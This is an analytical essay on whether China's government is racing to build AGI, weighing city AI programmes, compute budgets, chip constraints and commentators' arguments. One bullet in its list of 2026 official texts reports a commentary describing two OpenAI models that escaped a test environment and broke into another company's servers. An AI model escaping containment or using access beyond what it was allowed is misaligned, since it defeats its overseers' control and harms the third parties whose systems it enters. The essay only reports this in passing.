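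Commentators agree more about the tone. AI Safety in China calls the wording deliberately cautious, because "exploring pathways" implies neither that AGI is near nor confidence in any one approach. It also notes that the plan calls for developing general large models alongside industry-specific ones, so the government isn't betting only on scale. Costigan thinks the clause signals to researchers that AGI is worth pursuing, while the rest of the policy signals to companies that it shouldn't be their only pursuit. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (Chen 2026) calls the plan's whole treatment of AI "remarkably subdued" given the success of Chinese models.

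Chen's judgement seems too strong for a plan with an entire part on digital technology and a national AI+ programme, but the plan is indeed cautious about general AI. It calls for "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) and decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields, whereas for general AI it uses only the verb "explore". The plan is blunt about chips, which are at the centre of China's dispute with Washington, so a wish to avoid alarming rivals probably doesn't explain the milder wording on general AI.

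Such a verb amounts to permission for a city. An official in Beijing who wants to fund a new type of general agent can now cite a national plan, while officials elsewhere can ignore the subject without disobeying anyone.

### Copying and waste

The centre's permission can be expensive when every province uses it. The best-known cautionary example is Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), which began in 2017 with plans to invest more than 100 billion yuan in advanced chips, a national priority. A Wuhan district government backed the company, which hired a former senior executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry. The money ran out, the district took HSMC over in 2020, and it closed the next year without starting production.

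HSMC shows how far a local government may go to support a national priority without checking whether the project can work. An analyst who had taken the announced investment as a measure of China's progress in chips would have been badly wrong. The case doesn't show that programmes for general AI are hollow, because HSMC's founders had little experience of making chips, whereas Beijing and Shanghai have some of the country's best AI researchers.

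Arcesati sees a similar risk in AI. She writes that local governments short of cash are "jumping on the AI Plus bandwagon" while many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit. The rush to build data centres was an earlier example.

In July 2025 the People's Daily reported that Xi had complained to a national conference on cities that whenever officials proposed new projects, they named the same few things: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. He asked whether every province had to develop its industry in these directions. He was plainly criticising duplication, not AI. The following month the State Council sent its AI+ instructions to every province.

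The five-year plan repeats the criticism in drier language. It tells governments to avoid building too far ahead of demand and to stop inefficient investment, and it promises a list of what local governments may and may not do to attract companies. Areas with suitable conditions may develop computing power "moderately" (适度) where users need a fast response from nearby machines. Such rules threaten Beijing and Shanghai less than most places, because the plan designates them as international centres of innovation. A general AI contest in a smaller city that hopes to fill its data centres is much closer to what Xi criticised. If the centre enforces the rules, fewer places will be able to run such programmes just because others do, and the remaining programmes will be better evidence of what the centre wants.

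## Do the budgets and computing power fit an AGI drive?

Spending is a better test of a city's intent than wording. A city can repeat the central government's phrases at almost no cost, but a large computing cluster requires scarce, expensive AI chips, and a processor that is training one model is not available for anything else.

A government racing to AGI through large models would also concentrate its chips in a few places, for a few teams. During training, thousands of processors each do part of the work and then exchange results before the next step can begin. Slow connections leave processors idle, so developers usually put them in one building or on one campus.

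A failure to concentrate chips would count against a race to AGI, but heavy spending doesn't prove there is one, because the same chips can run chatbots for paying customers. 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that Alibaba attributes the growth of its AI cloud business to car makers, financial firms and biotech companies as well as AI laboratories.

### The figures on one scale

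Chinese officials count computing power in petaflops, companies report money, and American analysts often count chips. In its 2023 call, the industry ministry listed among its general AI tasks a Chinese training chip capable of more than 500 teraflops by 2025, using the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. A teraflop is a trillion calculations a second, and a petaflop is 1,000 teraflops, so two 500-teraflop chips provide 1 petaflop. The table converts computing figures into 500-teraflop chips and money into dollars a year.

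| Item | Date of figure | Original figure | Common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry's minimum cluster | August 2023, for 2025 | 1,024 processors, over 500 petaflops | About 1,000 chips |
| Shanghai's citywide target | December 2024, for end of 2025 | Over 100,000 petaflops | 200,000 chips |
| Beijing's total capacity | End of 2025 | 60,000 petaflops | 120,000 chips |
| Beijing's planned single cluster | January 2026, within two years | 100,000 Chinese processors | 100,000 chips |
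| Beijing's total target | 2026, for 2027 | About 200,000 petaflops | 400,000 chips |
| Bank of China programme | January 2025, over five years | 1 trillion yuan | $28 billion a year |
| Alibaba's investment plan | Early 2025, over three years | 380 billion yuan | $17.5 billion a year |
| Alibaba's actual spending | July to September 2026 | 50.5 billion yuan | $30 billion a year |
| Tencent's actual payments | July to September 2026 | 63.6 billion yuan | $38 billion a year |
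| Large Chinese firms, AI infrastructure | September 2026 forecast for 2026 | 932 billion yuan | $139 billion a year |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | October 2026 guidance for 2026 | $720–740 billion | $720–740 billion a year |

The rows that give sums of money overlap, since a company that borrows from the Bank of China to buy chips would appear in two of them. Companies' spending, in China as in the United States, shows what their managers expect to earn from AI. Only the bank's programme and the official targets are direct evidence of what the state wants.

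ChinaTalk's Skeptic dismissed the ministry's 1,024 processors as a rounding error next to American clusters. That number was a minimum, but 1,024 chips of 500 teraflops make 512 petaflops, only just above the total the ministry required, so its officials probably had clusters of about that size in mind. They planned to shortlist no more than about five applicants for each task. If all five had built the minimum, their clusters would have had about 5,000 processors in total.

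The Skeptic's other comparisons date from early 2025. ChinaTalk compared the Bank of China's $28 billion a year with the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, an American data-centre project. It also compared Alibaba's planned $17.5 billion a year with the $77.8 billion Amazon spent in 2024.

Both sides have since greatly increased their spending. Alibaba spent about 118 billion yuan in the six months to September 2026, almost as much as its 2025 plan implied for a whole year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts Amazon's spending guidance for 2026 at $220 billion.

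The Chinese total comes from Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, which puts American data-centre investment at about $800 billion in 2026, nearly six times as much. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, cites an earlier Rhodium estimate that the ratio was about ten in 2025. If the two estimates cover the same kinds of spending, China's investment is catching up in relative terms, though the gap in capacity may still grow. Caixin Global (2026) reports a Moody's forecast that American data centres will reach 100 gigawatts by 2030, against 67 for China.

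Another of the Skeptic's points is now weaker. In early 2025 no major Chinese AI start-up was valued above $3.3 billion, leaving aside DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that DeepSeek had raised more than $20 billion by November 2026. Tencent and the battery maker CATL backed its largest funding round. It is now harder to argue that nobody in China will invest heavily in a laboratory whose founder says he wants AGI.

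The state's own money has mostly gone elsewhere. Rhodium expects that even a more aggressive state effort would favour chips over frontier laboratories. This preference is hard to interpret, because a government that lacked chips would start with them whether it wanted AGI or just secure supplies for its phones, factories and army. The same doubt applies to the $47 billion third round of the "Big Fund", the state's semiconductor fund, which ChinaTalk's Believer cites as proof of commitment. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* compares state venture funding for AI with earlier state investment in solar panels and electric vehicles, which can be explained without any interest in AGI.

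### What could Shanghai's target train?

Shanghai's target of 100,000 petaflops equals 10²⁰ calculations a second. How large that is for an AGI project depends on the size of the model. In its 2023 call, the ministry asked for a model with a trillion parameters, which is a convenient example.

1. A standard estimate of the calculations needed for training is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data.
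2. Here N is 10¹². A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, so D is 2 × 10¹³.
3. C is therefore 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations.
4. Processors in a large training run might reach 40% of their rated speed, which leaves 4 × 10¹⁹ useful calculations a second.
5. Dividing C by that speed gives 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

On these assumptions, Shanghai's whole capacity could complete about ten such runs a year. Beijing's planned cluster of 100,000 processors would take about 70 days per run. The ministry's minimum cluster would take almost 19 years, so it cannot have been meant for training a model of this size.

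The result could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Shanghai's target does not specify the number format, and chips usually run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If officials counted in 8-bit, the target represents 100,000 chips instead of 200,000, and the run takes 70 days. Many recent models also activate only some of their parameters for each token, so training them takes less computation. But the leading American laboratories probably use far more than 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations for their largest models.

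A bigger problem is that the target covers the whole city. Cloud companies, telecoms operators, universities and others own the machines, and most of them have customers to serve. A team that secured a tenth of the total would need almost a year for the run. So Shanghai planned enough computing power for serious work on large models, but a citywide total doesn't show that anyone meant to devote it to one project. The 9.75 million yuan in its general AI research programme couldn't have paid for that.

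### Unable or unwilling?

American export controls could also explain the low figures. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that Chinese developers would build the clusters if they had the chips. On this view, the spending gap results from the controls and is weak evidence of what Beijing wants.

China is short of computing power for AI. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. 赛格大道 (2026) estimates in *全国500座智算中心* that the chipmaker SMIC can produce about 2.6 million AI chips a year, while demand for domestic AI chips exceeds 4.2 million.

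Chinese companies partly got round the controls by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, mostly in South-East Asia. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted these rentals too. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Companies would be unlikely to rent chips abroad unless they wanted to train larger models.

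Money is also short. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that "we simply can't afford to train the largest models available right now", according to a leaked transcript that Stan quotes. He said DeepSeek would need four of Huawei's 950 chips to match one Nvidia GB300. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks finance will probably matter more than chips in the long run.

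But a chip shortage explains why China has few chips better than it explains why they are scattered. A government that badly wants one result can ration scarce chips to get it. A cluster of 100,000 processors would take less than 4% of SMIC's estimated annual output. By Liang's conversion ratio, 100,000 Huawei 950s would equal 25,000 GB300s, far short of the American sites that Brookings says deploy hundreds of thousands of AI chips. China therefore can't match the largest American clusters, but the government could direct far more of its limited supply to one or two teams than it appears to have done.

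However, a government could want AGI and still decide against a central project. Rationing would take chips from companies that are earning money with them, and the leaders may think that several competing laboratories are more likely to succeed than one. DeepSeek, for example, was an outsider that no planner would have chosen in 2023. The government would then be relying on companies to race for AGI.

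### Are the chips still scattered in late 2026?

The Skeptic replied to the Believer that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had spread them over small sites that were often half empty. Other reports from the time support this. In The Star's *Tech war* (2024), an HSBC analyst said some government-backed centres sat idle because they were far from the biggest cities or too small for mainstream demand.

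Small, underused sites are still common. China had more than 500 AI computing centres in June 2026, with almost 400 more under construction or planned. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026) puts the actual use of AI computing power at 36.8%. Most state-owned or western centres with around a thousand processors use only 25% to 45% of their capacity, and most of those with fewer than 500 processors lose money. 赛格大道 blames superiors for assessing local officials by investment, server racks and petaflops, none of which depends on whether anybody uses the machines.

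The 36.8% figure, however, comes from a government research academy that counted 3.8 billion processor-hours available in 2025 and 1.4 billion used. About 430,000 processors running all year would supply 3.8 billion hours, while China's total AI capacity in March 2026 was equivalent to about 3.8 million chips of 500 teraflops. Even allowing for rapid growth during 2025, the academy probably left out most of the country's chips, perhaps including those that the big technology companies keep for their own use.

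Another widely quoted figure, 30%, is the product of two factors, so it does not mean that 70% of the chips are idle. *警惕算力泡沫* (科技四少, 2026) explains that Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud multiplied an efficiency factor of 0.6, for how fast the processors run compared with their rating, by a load factor of 0.5, for how fully the centres use them. Better software would improve the efficiency factor without any new customers. An Economic Daily commentary from November 2026 describes one centre whose use rose above 80% after the supplier's engineers tuned it.

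Centres with the best chips, Nvidia's or Huawei's Ascend processors, are running close to full capacity, according to 郭, while many of those with lesser brands stand idle. Leading computing platforms report 90% to 95% use. The Economic Daily mentions a large-model company that stopped accepting new subscribers because it was running out of computing power. An idle centre with a few hundred obscure processors would be little help to that company, since moving a model to an unfamiliar chip takes a lot of work.

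The Skeptic's reply is only half right today. Scattered, idle chips exist, but they are often the wrong chips, and they don't show that China's leading AI companies are unwilling to build large clusters. They are better evidence about the government, because local officials kept building small centres long after the Politburo endorsed general AI in April 2023. Distance from the coast doesn't excuse this, because it slows a chatbot's answers but matters little for training. A remote site with cheap electricity would suit a giant training cluster if it had enough good processors.

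Some centralisation of computing power has begun. Ulanqab, which held a general AI contest in 2023, now has about 12.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in operation or planned, against roughly 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025. National planners have tightened approval of new large centres and want to consolidate inefficient ones. ChinaTalk said in 2025 that centralised resources would make it reconsider its view. But the planners' stated aim is to reduce waste, and the companies moving to Ulanqab include Apple, an American company unlikely to be part of a Chinese national project.

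Alibaba told investors that its investment would be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and Tencent expects its spending to fall after 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026). A company in an all-out race would be unlikely to tell shareholders that its spending will peak. But both firms expect domestic chips to become cheaper and more plentiful, so they could spend less and still add computing power. Alibaba's managers also said that its own chips could support training very large models from early 2027.

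Brookings attributes China's course to both industry constraints and the government's policy focus, and the 2026 figures fit that view. The two causes would be easier to separate if the constraints eased, and Nvidia's H200 chips began to reach China in August 2026, according to Rhodium. If officials steer most of the chips to one or two laboratories, that will be better evidence of a race to AGI than any existing policy document. Export controls will look like a less complete explanation of China's course if the chips instead go to whichever cloud company has the most customers.

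### Paths that may need less computing power

The evidence on budgets and computing power bears only on the large-model route to AGI. Zhu's small-data approach and some brain-inspired designs might need far less computing power. If such a method led to human-level AI, China could get there without a cluster of 100,000 chips, and its low spending on computing would not have shown whether it was seeking AGI.

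The objection is valid but limited, because nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much computing power these paths would need, and it might be a great deal. A human brain runs on little energy, but simulating one on ordinary chips can take a lot of computing power, and BIGAI's planned simulations of whole societies would take a lot with almost any method. BIGAI also uses large language models, so methods that need less computing power may still depend on another organisation's very large training run. ChinaTalk's Skeptic adds that AI has a long history of research programmes that would have produced AGI "if only they worked".

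A serious drive along these paths would still cost money, but the money would go to scientists, laboratories, robots and long-term grants instead of chips. The known research grants are small, though the largest relevant sums may be in the apparently unpublished budgets of institutes such as BIGAI.

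## How much do the city programmes reveal about national intent?

The known budgets fit several explanations, and some of the most relevant budgets are apparently unpublished, so analysts still rely heavily on policy documents to judge what China's leaders want. Johnson made the most ambitious argument from these documents in October 2025, five weeks after the State Council released its AI+ opinions. Johnson saw the opinions as the completion of a national AGI strategy that cities and provinces had tried out first, whereas many commentators had read them as a sign that the government wanted to use AI and had little interest in AGI.

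### Johnson's case for a national strategy

In Johnson's account, the State Council's 2017 plan made AI that can generalise a research target. Xi Jinping gave this target political weight at a Politburo study session in October 2018, when he urged scientists to explore the uncharted frontiers of AI. Local governments began experimenting with AGI policies in 2020, starting with Beijing's support for BIGAI.

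Johnson's most original argument is that spreading AI through the economy and pursuing AGI support each other, whereas many analysts treat them as alternatives. Widespread use brings growth and public support for the Party, while frontier research gives China advanced models under its own control. He places both within the "new national system" (新型举国体制), in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products.

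This is plausible, and it explains how a government interested in AGI could still subsidise hospital chatbots. But it also makes Johnson's claim very hard to test. If spending on either the frontier or applications counts as support for an AGI strategy, almost no AI policy the State Council could have written would count against one. Johnson does make one prediction, that the government would soon set more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and agents. Five months later, the five-year plan's clause on general AI called only for exploration and set no target.

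His history of the term is also inconsistent. He relies on the 2017 plan's phrase about "data-driven" general AI theory, yet later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the same Chinese term by name. He may have meant that the State Council did not name general AI as a goal, which would be accurate, but then the plan would only weakly support an unbroken line from 2017 to 2025.

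Johnson treats Xi's 2018 speech similarly. He acknowledges that Xi did not use the term but writes that the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". He therefore counts both a document that uses the term and a speech that does not as evidence for his thesis.

Some of Johnson's examples come from outside the city governments. In 2024 the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national body, set up a centre for "AGI High-Performance Software". Its tasks include studying how large models work and finding new ways to write software that runs on many processors at once. A national institution's work is better evidence of national intent than a city's policy, but any developer of large models would want this research. Johnson also mentions Shanda, an investment firm that recruited a Tsinghua professor to build an AGI company to rival DeepSeek. He takes this as a private investor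 following the Party's priorities, but Shanda could equally have been following DeepSeek's success.

Another article from Johnson's think tank, Jamestown, reports doubts about AI among the Party elite. JumpCrisscross shared it on a technology forum in *PRC elites voice AI-skepticism*, where a reader listed its main points. According to that list, members of the elite worry that AI deployment is uncoordinated, may not produce growth and threatens jobs. Leaders can have these doubts and still want AGI, but the doubts fit poorly with a top-priority national project.

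### The reply to Eric Schmidt

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who led the CSET studies, reached a similar conclusion from the work of scientists and institutes. Writing for CSET, they responded to opinion articles by Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre. Schmidt and Shanahan had criticised the United States for focusing narrowly on AGI and praised China for applying AI throughout society.

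Hannas and Chang agreed with the criticism of the United States but objected to the picture of China. In their view, China spreads AI faster than the United States and at the same time pursues AGI by several routes. They cited scientists who consider embodied AI the approach most likely to produce an early form of AGI. They advised Americans to back several approaches with national resources.

The reply corrects a real mistake, because a government that spreads AI quickly has not necessarily given up on AGI. It is less convincing when it infers what "China" pursues from what scientists believe. The 2022 survey by Hannas and colleagues has the same weakness.

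### The case against a race

ChinaTalk asked a narrower question than Johnson did. It staged a debate over whether China is "AGI-pilled", which it defined as believing that AGI will probably arrive within years, not decades, and that this justifies very large investments. A government could want AGI eventually without meeting this definition. Johnson and ChinaTalk's Skeptic therefore disagree less than they seem to, although Johnson also writes of an "AGI race".

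In the debate, the Believer pointed out that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi within weeks of the company's breakthrough in early 2025. The Skeptic replied that the best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. The Skeptic added that Liang had supposedly discussed the coming Government Work Report with Li, yet the report was about applications of large models and about AI phones and computers. The Believer answered the point about seating well by noting that Huawei designs China's AI chips.

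The Skeptic also cited regulation. Baidu showed its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but had to wait months for permission to release it to the public. A government in a hurry would probably not have imposed such a delay. But the delay is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company can train its next model while it waits for a licence to release the last one.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer called this diplomatic rhetoric. That is possible, but a reader who dismisses an official's denial of a race should also give little weight to another official's talk of winning one.

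Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge AI risk researcher, found little evidence of a top-down Chinese effort to build AGI in his June 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argued that the story of a race serves the interests of Western companies. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* was also sceptical that September, calling the story "powerful, yet misleading". An American laboratory can use a Chinese rival to argue for public support or lighter regulation, but companies' interest in the claim does not make it false, and analysts still have to examine the Chinese evidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged an important gap in his own evidence, because he could not see into China's defence sector.

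Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, tried to explain in February 2026 why officials seemed so much less interested in AGI than the heads of Chinese AI companies. He gave three reasons:

- **Doubt about the path and the pace.** Chinese policies set dates for the adoption of AI but not for the arrival of some explosive advance in its abilities.
- **No belief that the winner takes all.** At a conference on AGI at Tsinghua University in January 2026, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, argued that Chinese teams can quickly copy and improve on a technical path once somebody else has proved it.
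- **A comparison with earlier technologies.** Officials treat AI like electricity or the internet, and the AI+ initiative resembles the "Internet+" policy of 2015. In Chan's words, "Nobody 'won' the internet."

The belief that China can catch up would make waiting a sensible strategy even for a government that wanted AGI. The Americans would pay for the failed experiments, and China would copy the successful one. Waiting would be a bad strategy if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a country in second place could never catch up. Many people in American laboratories expect that to happen, so the two countries' policies may differ mainly because of a disagreement about how AI will develop. Chan's explanation also implies that Chinese policy could change quickly after an American success.

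Chinese commentators outside the government often support him. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di describes a pragmatic path of specialised, useful systems instead of speculative breakthroughs towards AGI. Xinhua's *News Analysis* (2026), from late November, measures the progress of Chinese AI by its use in factories, power grids and hospitals. However, both writers are defending China's record against doubters, and that record is strongest in factories.

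### A position between the two

Chan wrote a month before the release of the five-year plan, which includes a clause on general AI. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian argues that this clause makes his position harder to hold. Because the plan names general AI and "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型) separately, she thinks "general AI" must now mean AGI. Her argument is reasonable but not proof, because planners often list a broad field alongside its best-known product.

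Qian concludes that the government is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She thinks interest in AGI spreads upward from scientists to officials. State-backed laboratories describe AGI research as a contribution to the AI+ initiative, and university researchers publish reports on how AGI could help manufacturing or public administration. Officials read about productivity, the scientists get funding, and the scientists' ideas gradually enter official plans. On this account, a city programme that includes both chatbots and brain-inspired AI may show how well local scientists understand what appeals to officials.

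Her best example is the Politburo's study session of April 2025. Zheng Nanning, a professor, gave the briefing. He thinks that AGI has to cope with physical surroundings and social life as well as process data, so the country's leaders have listened to a scientist who has an AGI programme in mind. But Chan points out that Xi did not mention AGI in his published remarks. If Zheng made the case for it that day, the omission suggests that Xi had some reservations, although an official readout is only a summary and may leave things out.

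### The army newspaper's essay on AGI

The gap that Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged matters because the army's newspaper, the PLA Daily, had already discussed AGI at length. On 21 January 2025 it printed a full-page essay on AGI and war by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the army's first large computer war-gaming system. An editor's note describes AGI as intelligence on a par with humans'. The essay uses the Latin letters "AGI", so the usual doubt about what the Chinese term means hardly applies.

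Rong and Hu expect AGI to do more than improve existing weapons. They think it would speed up science and give autonomous weapons such an advantage in attack that the best defence might be to strike first. They also warn readers to prepare for a surprise attack by an adversary that has AGI. Officers who believe this have an obvious reason to want AGI early.

Other passages fit less well with a race to AGI. Rong and Hu call large language models a representative form of AGI, so they apply the term to systems that already exist. They doubt that people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. An afterword says that whenever people think they have covered 90% of the road to more general AI, they may barely have passed the first 10%.

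The essay appeared in a long-running column on future warfare and contains no orders. In 2025 and 2026, Chinese military writing on AI turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models. The essay is good evidence that people close to China's senior commanders have thought seriously about AGI, and it shows that the concept is not foreign to the Chinese state. It is very weak evidence about what the army is building, and secret budgets would be far more informative about that.

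### What company founders want

Founders of Chinese AI companies are much more open about AGI. ChinaTalk's Believer quotes Yang Zhilin of Moonshot calling it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI with the Long March, the Communist army's retreat in the 1930s. According to Chan, Zhang Peng of Zhipu said that his company's original purpose was to explore what AGI is. But business leaders are divided. Robin Li of Baidu has said that the most powerful AI is still far from AGI, and according to Qian, Ren Zhengfei of Huawei prefers to concentrate on practical problems.

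The founders' aims show that some people in China are seeking AGI. They are also weak evidence about the state's intent, because officials know of these aims and have supported the companies anyway. State-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, and Premier Li Qiang invited Yan to a meeting in early 2026. But a government that cared only about exports and jobs would also support successful AI companies, whatever their founders hoped to build. Founders may talk about AGI partly because a grand aim attracts researchers and investors, while officials need results they can report within a few years.

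The founders' ideas have moved closer to those of American labs since Chan wrote. In November 2026 jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". His impression was that Chinese companies had come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

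### The *Qiushi* warning

In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Because it appeared there, the warning is a bigger problem for sceptics than anything a founder says. ChinaTalk's Believer had argued in 2025 that nobody would worry about extinction from AI without believing in truly transformative AI. The article makes it harder to defend Chan's February 2026 claim that official statements conveyed no expectation of AGI being just around the corner.

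Some Chinese readers take the Chinese phrase, 智能爆发, in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst", according to jacquesthibs. The translation makes only a modest difference, since the article describes an extreme danger either way. He also notes that the article does not call for slowing down.

The article's timing suggests it may have been meant to prepare Party officials for an AI agreement with the United States, though its warning could still be sincere. It came out three days before Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen. The day after the meeting, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted people to keep a role in military decisions. The Chinese government's account of the meeting is brief and adds little.

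Other official and state media texts from 2026 vary a good deal:

- In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed an interview in which the scientist Zeng Yi told a People's Daily commentator why safety should come first.
- In May, the head of a state think tank wrote in *Qiushi* that Xi regards new-generation AI as a strategic question for the country, in an article on 求是网, the journal's website.
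- In June, an essay by Yang Jianlei on 求是网 described AI as a new tool of production. He wrote that people do not really want a second kind of mind, independent of humans, and urged China to leave behind the Western habit of piling up computing power.
- In July, a commentator on 求是网 discussed two OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. He presented loss of control as a real risk but firmly rejected the idea of refusing to develop AI.
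- In September, The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reported that China had dismissed American talk of human extinction as "fearmongering".

An analyst could make the Party look alarmed or unconcerned by choosing which of these statements to quote. The *Qiushi* warning carries more authority than most of them, and it is evidence that the Party's theorists are aware of the possibility of very powerful AI. It is much weaker evidence that China is racing to build it. Fear of an intelligence explosion gives leaders a reason to get there first only if they also expect to control the result, and the warning was that they might not be able to.

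### Area specialists against technologists?

Professional background might seem to explain the whole dispute. Technologists in California expect AGI soon and assume that China must be racing for it, while specialists on China read the documents and find industrial policy. Chan comes close to this explanation when he describes a tendency in Washington to project its own ideas onto Beijing. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's debate said he had met more sceptics than believers at unofficial international dialogues on AI.

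The two sides of the dispute do not divide neatly by background. Hannas and Chang are China specialists who work from Chinese-language sources, and Johnson quotes Party documents in Chinese throughout. On the other side, Schmidt became prominent in Silicon Valley, and Ó hÉigeartaigh is mainly a specialist on AI risk. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, agrees with parts of both cases.

Hannas and Chang find a lot of state support for research that might lead to AGI. ChinaTalk and Chan find very little sign that the leadership is rushing to build it. Both findings can be correct because they answer different questions.

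They also disagree about how often Chinese officials would write about general AI without wanting AGI. The city programmes are strong evidence of national intent if this is rare, but very weak evidence if local officials put the leadership's latest phrase into every plan.

### How much should the city measures change a belief?

A simple calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on that expectation. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that China has a national AGI drive, meaning that its leaders are concentrating resources to build AGI first, and an 80% chance that it is pursuing ordinary industrial policy. These figures and the ones that follow are invented for illustration.

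Under an AGI drive, a city like Beijing would very probably issue something like its 2023 measures, so let that chance be 90%. Under plain industrial policy the chance might still be 70%. ChatGPT had made large models fashionable, the Politburo had just endorsed general AI, and local companies wanted cheap computing power. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives

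(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.18 / 0.74 ≈ 24%.

The measures raise the belief by only four percentage points, because they were likely in either case.

| Evidence | Chance under an AGI drive | Chance under industrial policy | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One city's measures | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| Ten provinces' measures, wrongly counted as independent | 90% each | 70% each | 76% |
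| A central computing project | 60% | 5% | 75% |

The second row shows how easily an analyst can misread a long list of local programmes. Each programme multiplies the odds of an AGI drive by 0.90/0.70, or about 1.29. Ten independent programmes would multiply them by about 12, raising the belief to 76%. But if nine provinces copied the first, their programmes would be about equally likely under either explanation, and the belief should stay at 24%. Xi's complaint that every province proposes the same few kinds of project is good evidence that copying is common.

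Real cases lie between these extremes. A province that only repeats the Politburo's phrase adds almost no evidence of national intent, while one that pays for expensive research with no obvious local use adds a bit more. Likewise, Beijing's long support for BIGAI is more informative than its subsidies for computing power.

The third row covers a different kind of evidence, which would be seen if the central government took scarce chips away from cloud companies and gave them to one or two laboratories for a giant training project. Even a government that wanted AGI might prefer to rely on competing companies, so the chance of seeing this under an AGI drive is only 60%. But ordinary industrial policy would almost never produce such a project, so this single observation would move the belief about as far as evidence from ten independent provinces.

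The absence of a central project is also evidence against a national drive for AGI. If there is a 40% chance that China would have no such project under a drive and a 95% chance under industrial policy, the absence of one lowers the probability of a drive from 24% to about 12%. This inference is weaker if projects can be kept secret. If outsiders would miss half of them, the probability falls only to about 19%.

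The 70% figure is the most open to dispute. If industrial policy alone would have produced Beijing's measures only 30% of the time, the measures would raise the belief from 20% to 43%, and Johnson's emphasis on them would be much easier to justify. But their history favours 70%, because most of their contents met the needs of local companies, and other provinces soon produced similar programmes when the Politburo and a ministry gave them a reason to.

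### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis called these kinds of evidence signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or action whose meaning depends on a shared understanding and which the sender uses to influence what others think. A promise of peace is a signal, and a government can make one just as easily when it is planning an attack. An index is a statement or action that observers believe is tied to the sender's real abilities or intentions, so it carries some evidence of its own. Storing fuel and ammunition near a border is closer to an index.

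The title of a municipal policy is mostly a signal. Officials can write "general AI" at the top of a document whether they want AGI, a promotion or a new data centre. They are writing for their superiors and local companies, so a reader in Washington can easily misread the title even if nobody meant to deceive foreigners. A central computing project would be closer to an index, meaning evidence that is hard to fake, because its chips could not serve paying customers at the same time.

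Chan's three indicators of a race are an attempt to find indices. All of them need updating:

- **Imports of American chips.** Chan argued that a government in a sprint would have let in as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible, while China hesitated in order to protect its own chip makers. H200s have reached China since August 2026. The hesitation still counts against a short race, but a government with a longer horizon might also protect domestic suppliers on which it would later depend.
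- **Centralised computing power.** Chan saw no sign in February that the state was taking over the data centres of Alibaba or Tencent. National planners have since begun to consolidate small centres, with less waste as the stated aim.
- **Open models.** Chan expected a racing government to keep its best models secret, whereas China was promoting free release. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such limits would be a change in the direction Chan said to watch for, but fear of misuse could explain them as well as a race could.

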